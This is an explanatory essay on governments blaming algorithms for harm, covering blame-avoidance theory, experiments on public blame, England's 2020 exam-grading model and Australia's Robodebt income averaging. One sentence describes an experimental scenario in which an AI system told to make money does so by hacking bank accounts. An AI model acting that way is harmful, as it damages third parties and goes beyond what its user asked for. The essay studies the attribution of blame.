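# Governments blaming algorithms: England's 2020 exam grades, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

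## Theories of blame avoidance and where an algorithm fits

Blame avoidance is what officeholders do to escape or limit blame for harm, before or after it occurs. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, at first mostly in connection with cuts to welfare benefits and later with many kinds of government failure. They began to consider algorithms as governments used them more widely. An algorithm here means any fixed calculation that officials use to make decisions about people, whether simple division or a model trained on data. When the calculation harms someone, the officials who ordered it can blame it. Three scandals raise the question of how often they do. One is the grading of England's cancelled exams in 2020, which the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed on a "mutant algorithm". Another is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government averaged people's incomes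 and demanded money they did not lawfully owe. The third is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and used a risk model to help choose whom to check.

An algorithm is an odd thing to blame, though, because it cannot resign, lose its pension or go to prison. The philosopher John Danaher calls this problem a "retribution gap", where people who see harm want to punish a culprit, but there is nobody to punish when a machine is to blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) gives the example of Arizona, where residents attacked self-driving cars and harassed their passengers after one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. This leaves open why an official would choose to blame something that cannot be punished.

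An official can escape blame without the machine being punished, as long as people stop looking for whoever made the decision before they reach the official. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts her four barriers to accountability. One was the "computer as scapegoat", the habit of blaming computers as if they were moral actors. Another was "many hands", the difficulty of saying whose fault a harm is when so many people contribute to a computer system. The second barrier reinforces the first, because someone who cannot easily tell which person caused an error may well settle for blaming the computer.

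### Weaver: why politicians fear blame more than they want credit

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the American political scientist R. Kent Weaver set out the basic argument that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. This is because voters have a negativity bias, meaning they react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. If a government takes ten pounds a week from a million people and gives it to another million, it loses more votes than it gains, because the losers are angrier than the winners are grateful. A politician who understands this will give up a good deal of credit to prevent a little blame. Fear of blame also tends to override other aims, since a politician who loses office cannot pursue any of them. But a government may not feel threatened at all if it has a safe majority or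 if voters cannot easily trace its part in a policy.

Weaver listed eight strategies that follow from this. Politicians can keep a politically damaging choice off the agenda, redefine the issue so that the losses are harder to see, or "throw good money after bad" by paying to protect the group that would lose. They can pass the buck, find a scapegoat, or jump on the bandwagon of whatever position has become popular. They can "circle the wagons" by sharing the decision so that nobody stands alone. The last strategy, "stop me before I kill again", is to tie their own hands against a popular measure they believe is bad.

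Passing the buck and scapegoating matter most for algorithms, and they are easily confused. Passing the buck means making someone else, or an automatic rule, take an unpopular decision. It happens in advance and requires formal authority, because ministers can only give away decisions that are theirs to make. They also lose control over the decision and most of the credit if it turns out well. Scapegoating means blaming someone or something else for harm that has already happened. The blamer gives up less and needs only an audience and a plausible culprit, but the culprit may dispute the blame. A civil servant can leak the memo in which she warned the minister, and a contractor can produce the specification it was told to meet. A formula can't produce such evidence, which may be a large part of its appeal as a scapegoat, although the people who built it usually can.

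Weaver in effect treated a formula as a way to pass the buck. He argued that blame avoidance leads politicians to give up discretion, even when it offers important chances to claim credit. The clearest case is the automatic indexation of benefits, the subject of his 1988 book *Automatic Government*. Indexation ties pensions to a price index by law, so legislators no longer vote from time to time on how much to raise them. They therefore lose one of the best chances to claim credit in politics, a generous vote before an election. A politician who cared mainly about credit would never agree to this, but one who feared blame for a stingy increase, or for the cost of a generous one, might.

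The idea that arithmetic can shield politicians from blame is therefore much older than machine learning. But indexation is a mild case, because the rule is set out in a statute, a pensioner can check it by hand, and it treats everyone on the same benefit alike. A risk score or a grading model benefits some people and harms others, and few of them can check the result.

### Hood's three strategies, and an algorithm in each

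In *The Blame Game* (2011), the British political scientist Christopher Hood distinguishes three kinds of blame-avoidance strategy, which Boerbaitz defines in a review of the book. A presentational strategy works through argument, excuses, timing and handling of the media, as when a ministry releases embarrassing figures late on the Friday before a holiday. An agency strategy allocates formal responsibility to another body or person, as when an official who must decide on the early release of dangerous prisoners relies on a commission of experts. A policy strategy works through the choice of policies or procedures. For example, if a helpline makes its staff read from a script, the manager can show after a bad call that the employee read it. Officials mostly use agency and policy strategies before anything has gone wrong, and presentational strategies afterwards.

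An algorithm can serve in all three. Its most visible use is as an excuse after the event, which companies make as readily as governments. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a 2021 preprint by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, opens with the German airline Lufthansa. Its fares jumped in 2017 after its main domestic rival went bankrupt, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

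The agency strategy applies when a public body buys its algorithm from another organisation. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, observe that private firms develop most of the algorithms governments use, because agencies cannot afford the engineers. Intellectual property law often keeps the data and the model out of public view. The public body can refer questions to the vendor, which can decline to answer them.

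As a policy strategy, the algorithm replaces judgement with a fixed rule, or at least gives the person who judges a number to cite in defence of the decision. The legal scholar Harry Surden, quoted by Ozer and colleagues, imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant commits another crime, the score is on record, so following the score is safer for the judge. Some evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges do reason this way. The researcher Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases, and suggested that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. This explanation is a conjecture, because a judge who simply trusted the score would act the same way.

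Interviews give more direct evidence of motive. In *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy*, Wenzelburger used them to study how the criminal justice system of Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, adopted COMPAS, a commercial program that scores offenders by risk. The program appealed to its users because it turned a frightening uncertainty into a statistical risk and offered a way to avoid blame for decisions that might end in harm.

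Motive is the theory's weak point. Boerbaitz objects that to show blame avoidance, researchers must either expose what officials really wanted or guess it from the consequences, and that officials who delegate can nearly always cite efficiency. Hood replies that the same reorganisation may both deflect blame and improve the service, so the choice between the two explanations can be a false one. That is fair, but agencies buy algorithms to save money, work faster and treat like cases alike, so an agency's use of a formula does not by itself prove that it was trying to avoid blame. Proving that requires documents or testimony about what officials knew and intended, or at least a record of what they said when things went wrong.

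### Agency laundering, and the worker at the end of the line

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham offer a test that relies less on motive. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call the wrong they have in mind "agency laundering", by comparison with money laundering, in which a criminal mixes dirty cash with the takings of an honest business. ("Agency" here means a person's capacity to act and answer for it, whereas Hood's agency strategy concerns organisations and who holds which job.) An agent launders agency when five conditions hold:

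1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. The agent sees to it that something else, whether a process, a person or a body, becomes part of the cause of what happens there.
3. The agent credits that other thing, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how far the agent's own choices caused the outcome.
5. As a result, the agent fails to give a proper account of events for which the agent is responsible.

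Their illustration is a department chair who wants to abolish a field of study and has the power to do it. To avoid the anger of the field's supporters, the chair gives the decision to a committee whose members all want the field abolished, and afterwards says that the committee decided. The fifth condition matters most. Under it, a chair who sets up a committee out of real commitment to shared government is not laundering anything, even if the chair expects the same result, because the only thing to explain is the decision to set up the committee.

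In the book's public-sector case, schools in Houston, Texas, dismissed teachers based on EVAAS, a system that scores teachers from their pupils' test results. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that pupils' progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and that the American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. The dismissed teachers were told that they were ineffective, but not why the district had chosen to fire people based on that measure.

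The definition's first condition is weak because the parties in a real scandal often disagree about exactly who was responsible for what, and the test cannot be used to resolve that disagreement.

Blame can also shift from the algorithm to the people operating it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for a human to check an algorithm's output, and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. But because the policies give a person the final say, front-line staff are blamed for errors that come from the system's design or the political aims behind it, neither of which they control.

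Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police acted on a false match from a facial recognition system. The firms behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Because the officials defended the algorithm, this case doesn't fit a theory in which officials always blame the machine.

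Rubel and colleagues and Green disagree about *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores when passing sentence, so long as they kept their own discretion. Rubel and colleagues regard the ruling as a model of how to avoid laundering, because it made clear that the court remained responsible for the sentence. Green regards it as false comfort, because there is no reason to consult a score that may not change the sentence, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not correct the score's errors. Both can be right, since stating who is responsible helps the person who later demands an explanation but does not make the score more accurate.

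### Does blaming the machine work?

The best-known experimental evidence that the public accepts the excuse comes from Germany. Feier and colleagues ran six laboratory sessions at a university in 2019 with 149 participants, whose average age was 23. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or those of an agent would determine another person's payment. The agent was another human for 76 participants and an algorithm for 73. The researchers had set the algorithm to perform exactly as well as the people in the room. For each combination of choice and outcome, participants then said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had made this choice for them, up to 40 units (€4) either way.

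| Agent and outcome | Mean reward if the person used own work | Mean reward if the person delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.720 |
| Human, failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.559 |
| Machine, success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 0.106 |
| Machine, failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 0.041 |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. People who delegated to a machine that failed received more than people who failed by themselves, while delegating to a human who failed brought no significant benefit. This is weak evidence. The gap is 4.43 units, or about 44 cents, and even people who failed earned a reward on average, so "less punishment" means a slightly larger reward. The preprint's tests also compare delegating with not delegating only within each group. None of them compares the machine group's gap of 4.43 with the human group's gap of 0.97, which would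 be necessary to support the claim about machines. Participants delegated to the machine 56.2% of the time and to the human 46.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The survey experiments by Ozer and colleagues are closer to public life, and they suggest the opposite. American respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Some read that the judge decided alone. Others read that the judge had followed, or had overruled, the advice of an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The first study pooled two representative samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Blame on the judge rose by about 9% of the scale when the judge had followed the algorithm and by about 6% when the judge had overruled it. Respondents also blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any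 less as a result. A second study with 1,423 people found effects in the same direction, but they were too small to be statistically significant. A cautious interpretation is that the algorithm made no difference to how much people blamed the judge, which would still mean that officials cannot count on an algorithm to deflect blame.

In the second study, about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm seemed to come from a belief that judges should rely more on their own judgement. "They hold the office", one respondent wrote. The researchers warn that this kind of analysis is fragile, but it would explain why the German result differs, since a student who delegates a puzzle neglects no duty, while a judge who delegates a sentence may well be neglecting one. A minister's position is more like the judge's.

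Newer studies disagree about whether governments receive less blame when they use algorithms. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. They assigned less responsibility when the organisation had bought the algorithm from outside than when it had built it, as Hood's agency strategy would predict. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 citizens in China blamed government less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. The two studies differ in country, political system and the kind of wrong, and any of these could explain the conflicting results. The Chinese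 study also found that information about how deserving the victims were increased the blame, which matters once newspapers print victims' stories.

How people picture the machine also seems to affect whom they blame. In an experiment described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI a mean blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. That user differs from an official who approves a formula and its purpose, because the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose the harmful means. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that people's reactions to a machine depended on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame machines, and that making the system explainable made no difference. Earlier findings on automated cars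 conflict, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). One experiment found less blame for the automated member of a driving team when both drivers erred, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested.

Officials can also accept blame instead of deflecting it. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) ran survey experiments, using both invented and real material, about elected executives who either accepted responsibility after a crisis or shifted it, especially to bureaucrats. Accepting blame preserved more public support, apparently because it improved people's view of the executive's character. The experiments concerned human scapegoats, and an algorithm might work better because people don't feel sorry for it. But if executives keep support by appearing to take responsibility, the choice of scapegoat should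 not matter much.

Officials may still delegate decisions to algorithms because it makes those decisions easier to live with, whatever the public thinks. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, offered people a real choice between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and another that would buy vitamin A for seven. Participants delegated the choice significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was a human. They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, which seems a convenient belief. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes a related experiment in which people divided ten dollars between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, although it took extra time, and they gave the stranger significantly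 less than those who did not, though selfish people may simply have been more likely to choose it.

All these experiments tell respondents who decided, what the algorithm did and who suffered, which are the facts people dispute in a real scandal. In a real case, officials hold the files, and it can take months or years for outsiders to learn who approved the formula or who warned against it. The experiments also leave out opposition parties, courts and inquiries, and no respondent sees a minister blame the software and a leaked email contradict the minister days later. A shift of a few points on a blame scale cannot show whether a minister would have had to resign. Finding that out requires following what officials said and what happened to them afterwards, as Hood and colleagues did with earlier exam failures in Britain.

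## England's 2020 exam grades and the "mutant algorithm"

On 18 March 2020, five days before the first national lockdown, Boris Johnson's government cancelled that summer's GCSE and A level exams in England. Pupils normally take GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, and universities use A levels to select students. Pupils would still receive grades, and the later dispute over blame was largely about who had decided how to calculate them.

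For *Knowledge, Expertise and Policy in the Examinations crisis in England*, Ozga, Baird and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved, including civil servants and members of Ofqual, England's exam regulator. Ofqual had wanted to hold at least some socially distanced exams, or to delay them, but the government cancelled them without consulting it further. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to standardise results across schools and to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

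Williamson therefore set the aim and left the method to Ofqual, but the aim ruled out many methods. Teachers tend to predict better grades than pupils go on to achieve, so keeping grades in line with previous years meant overriding a lot of teachers. A government official told Ozga and colleagues that if avoiding grade inflation is the main aim, "you end up with an algorithm". (Baird sat on the group that advised Ofqual on grading, so this account comes partly from the inside.)

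Ofqual tested 11 statistical models by using earlier years' data to predict the 2019 results. It chose the most accurate one and called it the direct centre-level performance model, "centre" being the exam boards' word for a school or college. Some respondents to its consultation had warned that relying on schools' past results might harm very able pupils at schools with poor records. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help, but withdrew when Ofqual asked it to sign a confidentiality agreement.

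### How the model worked

For each pupil in each subject, schools submitted a centre assessment grade, the grade they thought the pupil would have achieved in the exam. They also ranked all their pupils taking each subject. Ofqual wanted the rankings because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

The model then worked out how many of each grade a school should receive. Ofqual sets out the calculation in its interim report of August 2020, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. For each grade *k* at school *j*:

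$$P_{kj} = (1 - r_j)\,c_{kj} + r_j\,(c_{kj} + q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

which simplifies to

$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

- *P* is the share of the school's 2020 pupils who should get grade *k* or better.
- *c* is the share of its pupils who did so in the past, over three years in the case of A levels.
- *p* is the share of those past pupils who would have done so if they had made the same progress from their GCSE results as pupils nationally.
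- *q* is the same prediction for the 2020 pupils.
- *r* is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, either in the past years or in 2020, whichever is lower.

The model started from a school's past results, then raised them if the 2020 pupils had done better at GCSE than earlier pupils, or lowered them if they had done worse. It adjusted the results less if few pupils had GCSE records.

Suppose 20 pupils at a school are taking a subject, and over the previous three years 60 pupils took it and got 6 As, 24 Bs and 30 Cs. Then *c* is 10% for an A and 50% for a B or better. If this year's pupils have the same GCSE results as the earlier ones, *q* equals *p* and there is no adjustment. The top two pupils in the ranking get As, the next eight get Bs and the other ten get Cs. Even if the teachers proposed six As, the pupils ranked third to sixth get Bs, because the formula doesn't use the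 grades teachers proposed.

A stronger year group would get better grades. If the national pattern predicted ten percentage points more As for these pupils than for their predecessors, the school would get four As, or three if only half the pupils had GCSE records. The extra As would go to the next pupils in the ranking. A pupil's GCSE results affected how many of each grade the school received, but did not directly affect that pupil's own grade.

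The model then turned each pupil's position into a notional mark, and Ofqual had the exam boards set national grade cut-offs in each subject so that the totals fitted a national prediction. This could still move a pupil close to a cut-off up or down a grade.

The model could also fail pupils whose teachers had expected them to pass. Ofqual's interim report works through the example of a school with 35 pupils, where the formula predicts that 96.9% will get at least an E, the lowest pass. That leaves about one pupil below an E, so the pupil ranked last is provisionally ungraded. Across England, teachers proposed a fail for 0.3% of A-level entries, while the model failed 1.8%.

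### The exception for small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a handful of pupils take a subject, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the past data, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two:

$$\bar{n}_j = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{\text{2020}}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

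If the harmonic mean was below 5, pupils received the grades their teachers had proposed. Above 15, the statistical prediction alone determined how many of each grade the school got. Between 5 and 15, the model blended the two. A school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 in the past data has a harmonic mean of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

Ofqual knew this would raise grades, since teachers' grades were likely to be generous. It simulated three pairs of thresholds on 2019 data and estimated that they would raise the share of A-level grades at A or above by 0.43, 0.89 or 1.51 percentage points. It chose the middle pair. It also considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but rejected this because it would have penalised their pupils for other schools' generosity. Pupils in small classes still had an advantage over everyone else competing for the same university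 places.

### Who lost and who gained

Without some adjustment, grades would have risen far more than in any previous year. The figures below are the percentages of A-level entries in England at each grade or better.

| | A* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exam results | 7.7 | 25.2 | 51.1 | 75.5 |
| Teachers' proposed grades, 2020 | 13.9 | 37.7 | 64.9 | 87.0 |
| Grades from the model, 2020 | 8.9 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 78.0 |

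The model brought the figures down by lowering 39.1% of teachers' proposed grades, about 281,000 in total. It lowered 3.5% by two grades or more and raised 2.2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers' proposal, but a one-grade reduction can lose a pupil a university place.

Its evidence on accuracy has a similar weakness. In tests on the 2019 results that left out the smallest classes, the model's predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But the tests assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly, which Ofqual had no way to test.

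The exception for small classes helped some subjects much more than others. In Latin, 72.4% of schools had classes small enough for the teachers' grades to stand, compared with 9.1% in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.4 points above it in mathematics.

It probably helped private schools too. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, while the share at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups, rose by 0.3. Ofqual attributed this to normal yearly variation, but in 2019 no type of school's share had changed by more than 1.9 points. Its figures don't separate the effect of class size from other causes. Ofqual also compared results by sex, ethnicity and deprivation with those of 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence that the process had introduced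 bias. Because that comparison only measures changes in the gaps between groups, it can't show whether an able pupil at a weak school got the right grade.

### Who blamed whom

English ministers had warning of trouble because Scotland published its results first. On 4 August Scotland's exam body, the Scottish Qualifications Authority, lowered about 125,000 of the grades teachers had proposed. Scottish ministers defended the reductions for several days. Then the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, apologised and said her government had got it wrong, and on 11 August the education secretary, John Swinney, restored the teachers' grades.

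The next day, Williamson promised English pupils a "triple lock". They could use the model's grade, a valid mock exam result, or the result of a new exam in the autumn. This was a policy strategy in Hood's terms, because it changed the procedure in advance to give anyone with a bad grade another option. A-level results came out on 13 August, and Johnson called them "robust". This was a simple presentational strategy, since he was denying that there was a problem and, at this stage, vouching for the algorithm.

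Pupils protested, and parents complained to their members of parliament. On 17 August the government abandoned the model. Under Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020), pupils received their teachers' grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. Weaver would call this jumping on the bandwagon. It was also a case of what he calls throwing good money after bad, although the government compensated pupils with higher grades instead of money. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose to an estimated 37.7%, the grade inflation that Williamson had told Ofqual to prevent.

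Williamson apologised, but he also said that Ofqual had not delivered the system it had assured ministers they would get. The agency strategy made this scapegoating possible, because an independent regulator had designed the model and could plausibly be blamed. But Ofqual could also defend itself publicly, and its chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee on 2 September that Williamson had cancelled the exams without consulting it further.

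Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the top civil servant in the Department for Education, would leave because Johnson had concluded that the department needed new official leadership. Slater's removal is the clearer case of scapegoating, since the prime minister kept the minister Slater served, whereas Collier was responsible for the model and had defended it. In Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for awarding qualifications this summer*, published in May, she had called the arrangements "the fairest way" of giving pupils the grades they needed.

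On the day of the announcement about Slater, Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades had almost been "derailed by a mutant algorithm". People remember this remark, and it fits Weaver's definition of scapegoating and Hood's definition of a presentational strategy. But it came nine days after the U-turn, when ministers had already blamed Ofqual and two officials were leaving, so the algorithm was a scapegoat in addition to the human ones.

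There is no sign that the model had changed into something nobody intended, though the word "mutant" also suggests this. It kept grades close to those of previous years, as Williamson had asked, using the method Ofqual had chosen. In its interim report, Ofqual described even the large rises in subjects with many small classes as a sign of the approach "operating as intended". The problem was that ministers and the regulator had agreed on an aim that required lowering hundreds of thousands of grades, and then found that the public would not accept it.

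Johnson's two remarks look a lot like agency laundering. He first described the results as reliable, then spoke of the model as though it had acted alone, which concealed his government's part in choosing the model's purpose. But responsibility was disputed, since ministers could say that grading was Ofqual's job, while Ofqual could say that it was following a ministerial direction.

### Did delegation protect the ministers?

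Hood and colleagues studied two earlier exam failures, and their findings cast doubt on whether delegation protects ministers. In 2000 the Scottish Qualifications Authority sent thousands of pupils late or incorrect results. In 2002 head teachers accused English exam boards of manipulating A-level grades under pressure from the regulator of the time. In both cases an arm's-length body ran or supervised the exams, and its chief executive or chair lost his job. The Scottish education minister, Sam Galbraith, was also out of his post within months, and Estelle Morris resigned as England's education secretary in October 2002, although she had other troubles as well.

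Williamson did better, and stayed in office until September 2021. It is hard to credit this to blaming Ofqual or the algorithm. Johnson had a majority of 80, and Weaver's theory predicts that a government with a safe majority will feel less threatened by blame. The Scottish government apologised promptly, while Johnson's spent more effort on blaming officials, yet Swinney was also still education secretary in autumn 2020, after surviving a vote of no confidence. The head of the Scottish Qualifications Authority kept her job too. The experiments by Miller and Reeves suggest that Williamson would have lost less support by accepting blame than by shifting it, but two cases in the middle of a pandemic can't confirm that.

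### The evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry

Williamson answered questions about this under oath at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The most damaging evidence concerned a written warning he received before the results came out. It came from Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools and had been a senior official in Williamson's department. Coles objected that the model would discard teachers' grades entirely for larger classes, and that schools' results vary too much from year to year for past performance to predict them accurately in most cases.

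Williamson met Coles soon afterwards and referred him to the schools minister, Nick Gibb, and an adviser. According to Coles, Williamson said at the meeting that Coles might be right but that it was too late to do anything. Williamson told the inquiry that he didn't remember saying this, but he accepted that he had understood the objection and that it should have made the government change the system.

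His main defence was that Ofqual had repeatedly assured him the model was fair, and that the experts on assessment worked there rather than in his department. He received detailed results only the evening before publication. He believed that if he had ordered Ofqual to scrap the model, its chief regulator and whole board would have resigned. Johnson made a similar argument in his evidence that month, saying that "Ofqual came up with this system".

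That is correct as far as the formula goes. Ofqual chose the model, set the thresholds for small classes and told ministers that the model worked, but it did not choose the aim. When the inquiry's counsel suggested to Williamson that he, as well as Ofqual, had been driving moderation, he said he was driving it because every teaching union and head teacher he spoke to had told him it was necessary.

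The minister had a point about the support for moderation. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all adopted some form of it, partly because they feared that teachers' unadjusted grades would disadvantage poorer pupils. Even Coles agreed that grades needed moderating and objected only to the method. But wide support for moderation is a weak defence of this particular model, especially from a minister who had received a letter explaining what was wrong with it.

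Williamson now thinks that any system that overruled teachers would have failed, because people would always trust the teacher who knew the child. He said he spent about 72 hours in "desperate negotiations" with Ofqual while trying to change the system, sometimes waiting six hours for its board to finish a meeting. He advised any successor in a similar emergency to bring the work into the department and direct it from there. As Weaver would expect, Williamson had lost control of the decision by passing the buck, but he still had to apologise for the result.

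The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has not yet published its conclusions on exams. Its most recent report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), appeared on 19 November 2026. Its report on children and young people (Module 8) is due in the first half of 2027, according to *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule* (2026).

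## Robodebt: averaged incomes and unlawful debts in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a far simpler calculation than England's grading model, but ran for more than four years before the government abandoned it. From 2015 to 2019, the federal government used tax records to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had been overpaid welfare benefits, and demanded the money back. Many of them owed nothing. The conservative Coalition governed throughout, and Scott Morrison, the social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme, later became prime minister.

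The Department of Human Services paid benefits and checked claims, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and the law. This division of responsibility later made it easier to dispute who was at fault.

### How the scheme worked

People on benefits reported their earnings for each fortnight, because their entitlement depended on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year, or over part of it. Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, its officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. Robodebt replaced most of this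 work with an automated process:

1. A computer compared the pay that employers had reported with the income the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, Human Services sent a letter asking the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This is income averaging.
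4. If the averaged income would have reduced the person's benefit in any fortnight, the system treated the reduction as an overpayment and raised a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty.
5. Human Services then took the money from the person's current benefits or tax refund, or arranged repayments, and used debt collectors if the person did not respond.

After a pilot in 2015, Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016. The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

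### How averaging created a false debt

Suppose someone has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and lives on benefits. The person then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 over the remaining 13 fortnights. This person has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. But dividing A$26,000 by 26 gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the supposed overpayment is:

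$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 13 \times 450 = 5850$$

The person appears to owe A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, because of money earned after leaving benefits. (The actual rates were more complicated.) If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, all the income would have fallen in the second half of the year and there would have been no debt. But employers only had to report which financial year the pay belonged to.

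Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Averaging therefore rarely gave the right amount, though this figure doesn't show how many of the debts were too high.

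### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. An average could be good evidence if something else, such as the recipient's confirmation, showed that the person's pay was steady, but an average alone could not prove an overpayment. The officials who designed the scheme thought the Act allowed averaging, but they had misread a section that permits it only in specific circumstances.

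The scheme got around this lack of proof by requiring recipients to show that they did not owe a debt. Previously, an officer had to establish that a debt existed. The records recipients needed could be five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help.

Many people never received the letters, because the department used old addresses. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials could expect that most would not reply and that the system would average their incomes. Officials also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Even a truthful reply could lead to a debt, because some people confirmed their employer's correct figure without knowing that the department would average it. The Royal Commission found that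 by late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### How the legal warning disappeared

Officials in the compliance branch of Human Services came up with the scheme in 2014, when they were under pressure to find savings. Lawyers at Social Services advised that year that averaging might not comply with the law. A February 2015 briefing, known as the executive minute, included Social Services' view that the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and consider the legal changes it needed.

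By 3 March, officials had prepared a Cabinet submission that did not mention averaging. They wrote that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the government assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

Officials had kept averaging in the scheme itself, and could not have removed it without losing the savings. They planned 866,857 checks, but Human Services could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, as Information Age reports. At that rate, the checks would have taken at least 29 years.

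In 2017, after news stories about wrong debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began to examine whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services first sent him a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort", but not the 2014 advice, which contained the lawyers' warning. When he asked for earlier advice, officials sent it but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services resumed the online system, which it had paused in January.

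The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of the practice were unlawful. It later cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and promised to refund what people had overpaid.

### What the scheme cost

Ministers expected the 2015 budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and collected more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). But the savings never materialised, because officials had overestimated the number and size of the debts and had to hire many more staff when the online system failed. The government then owed refunds of money it had counted as savings.

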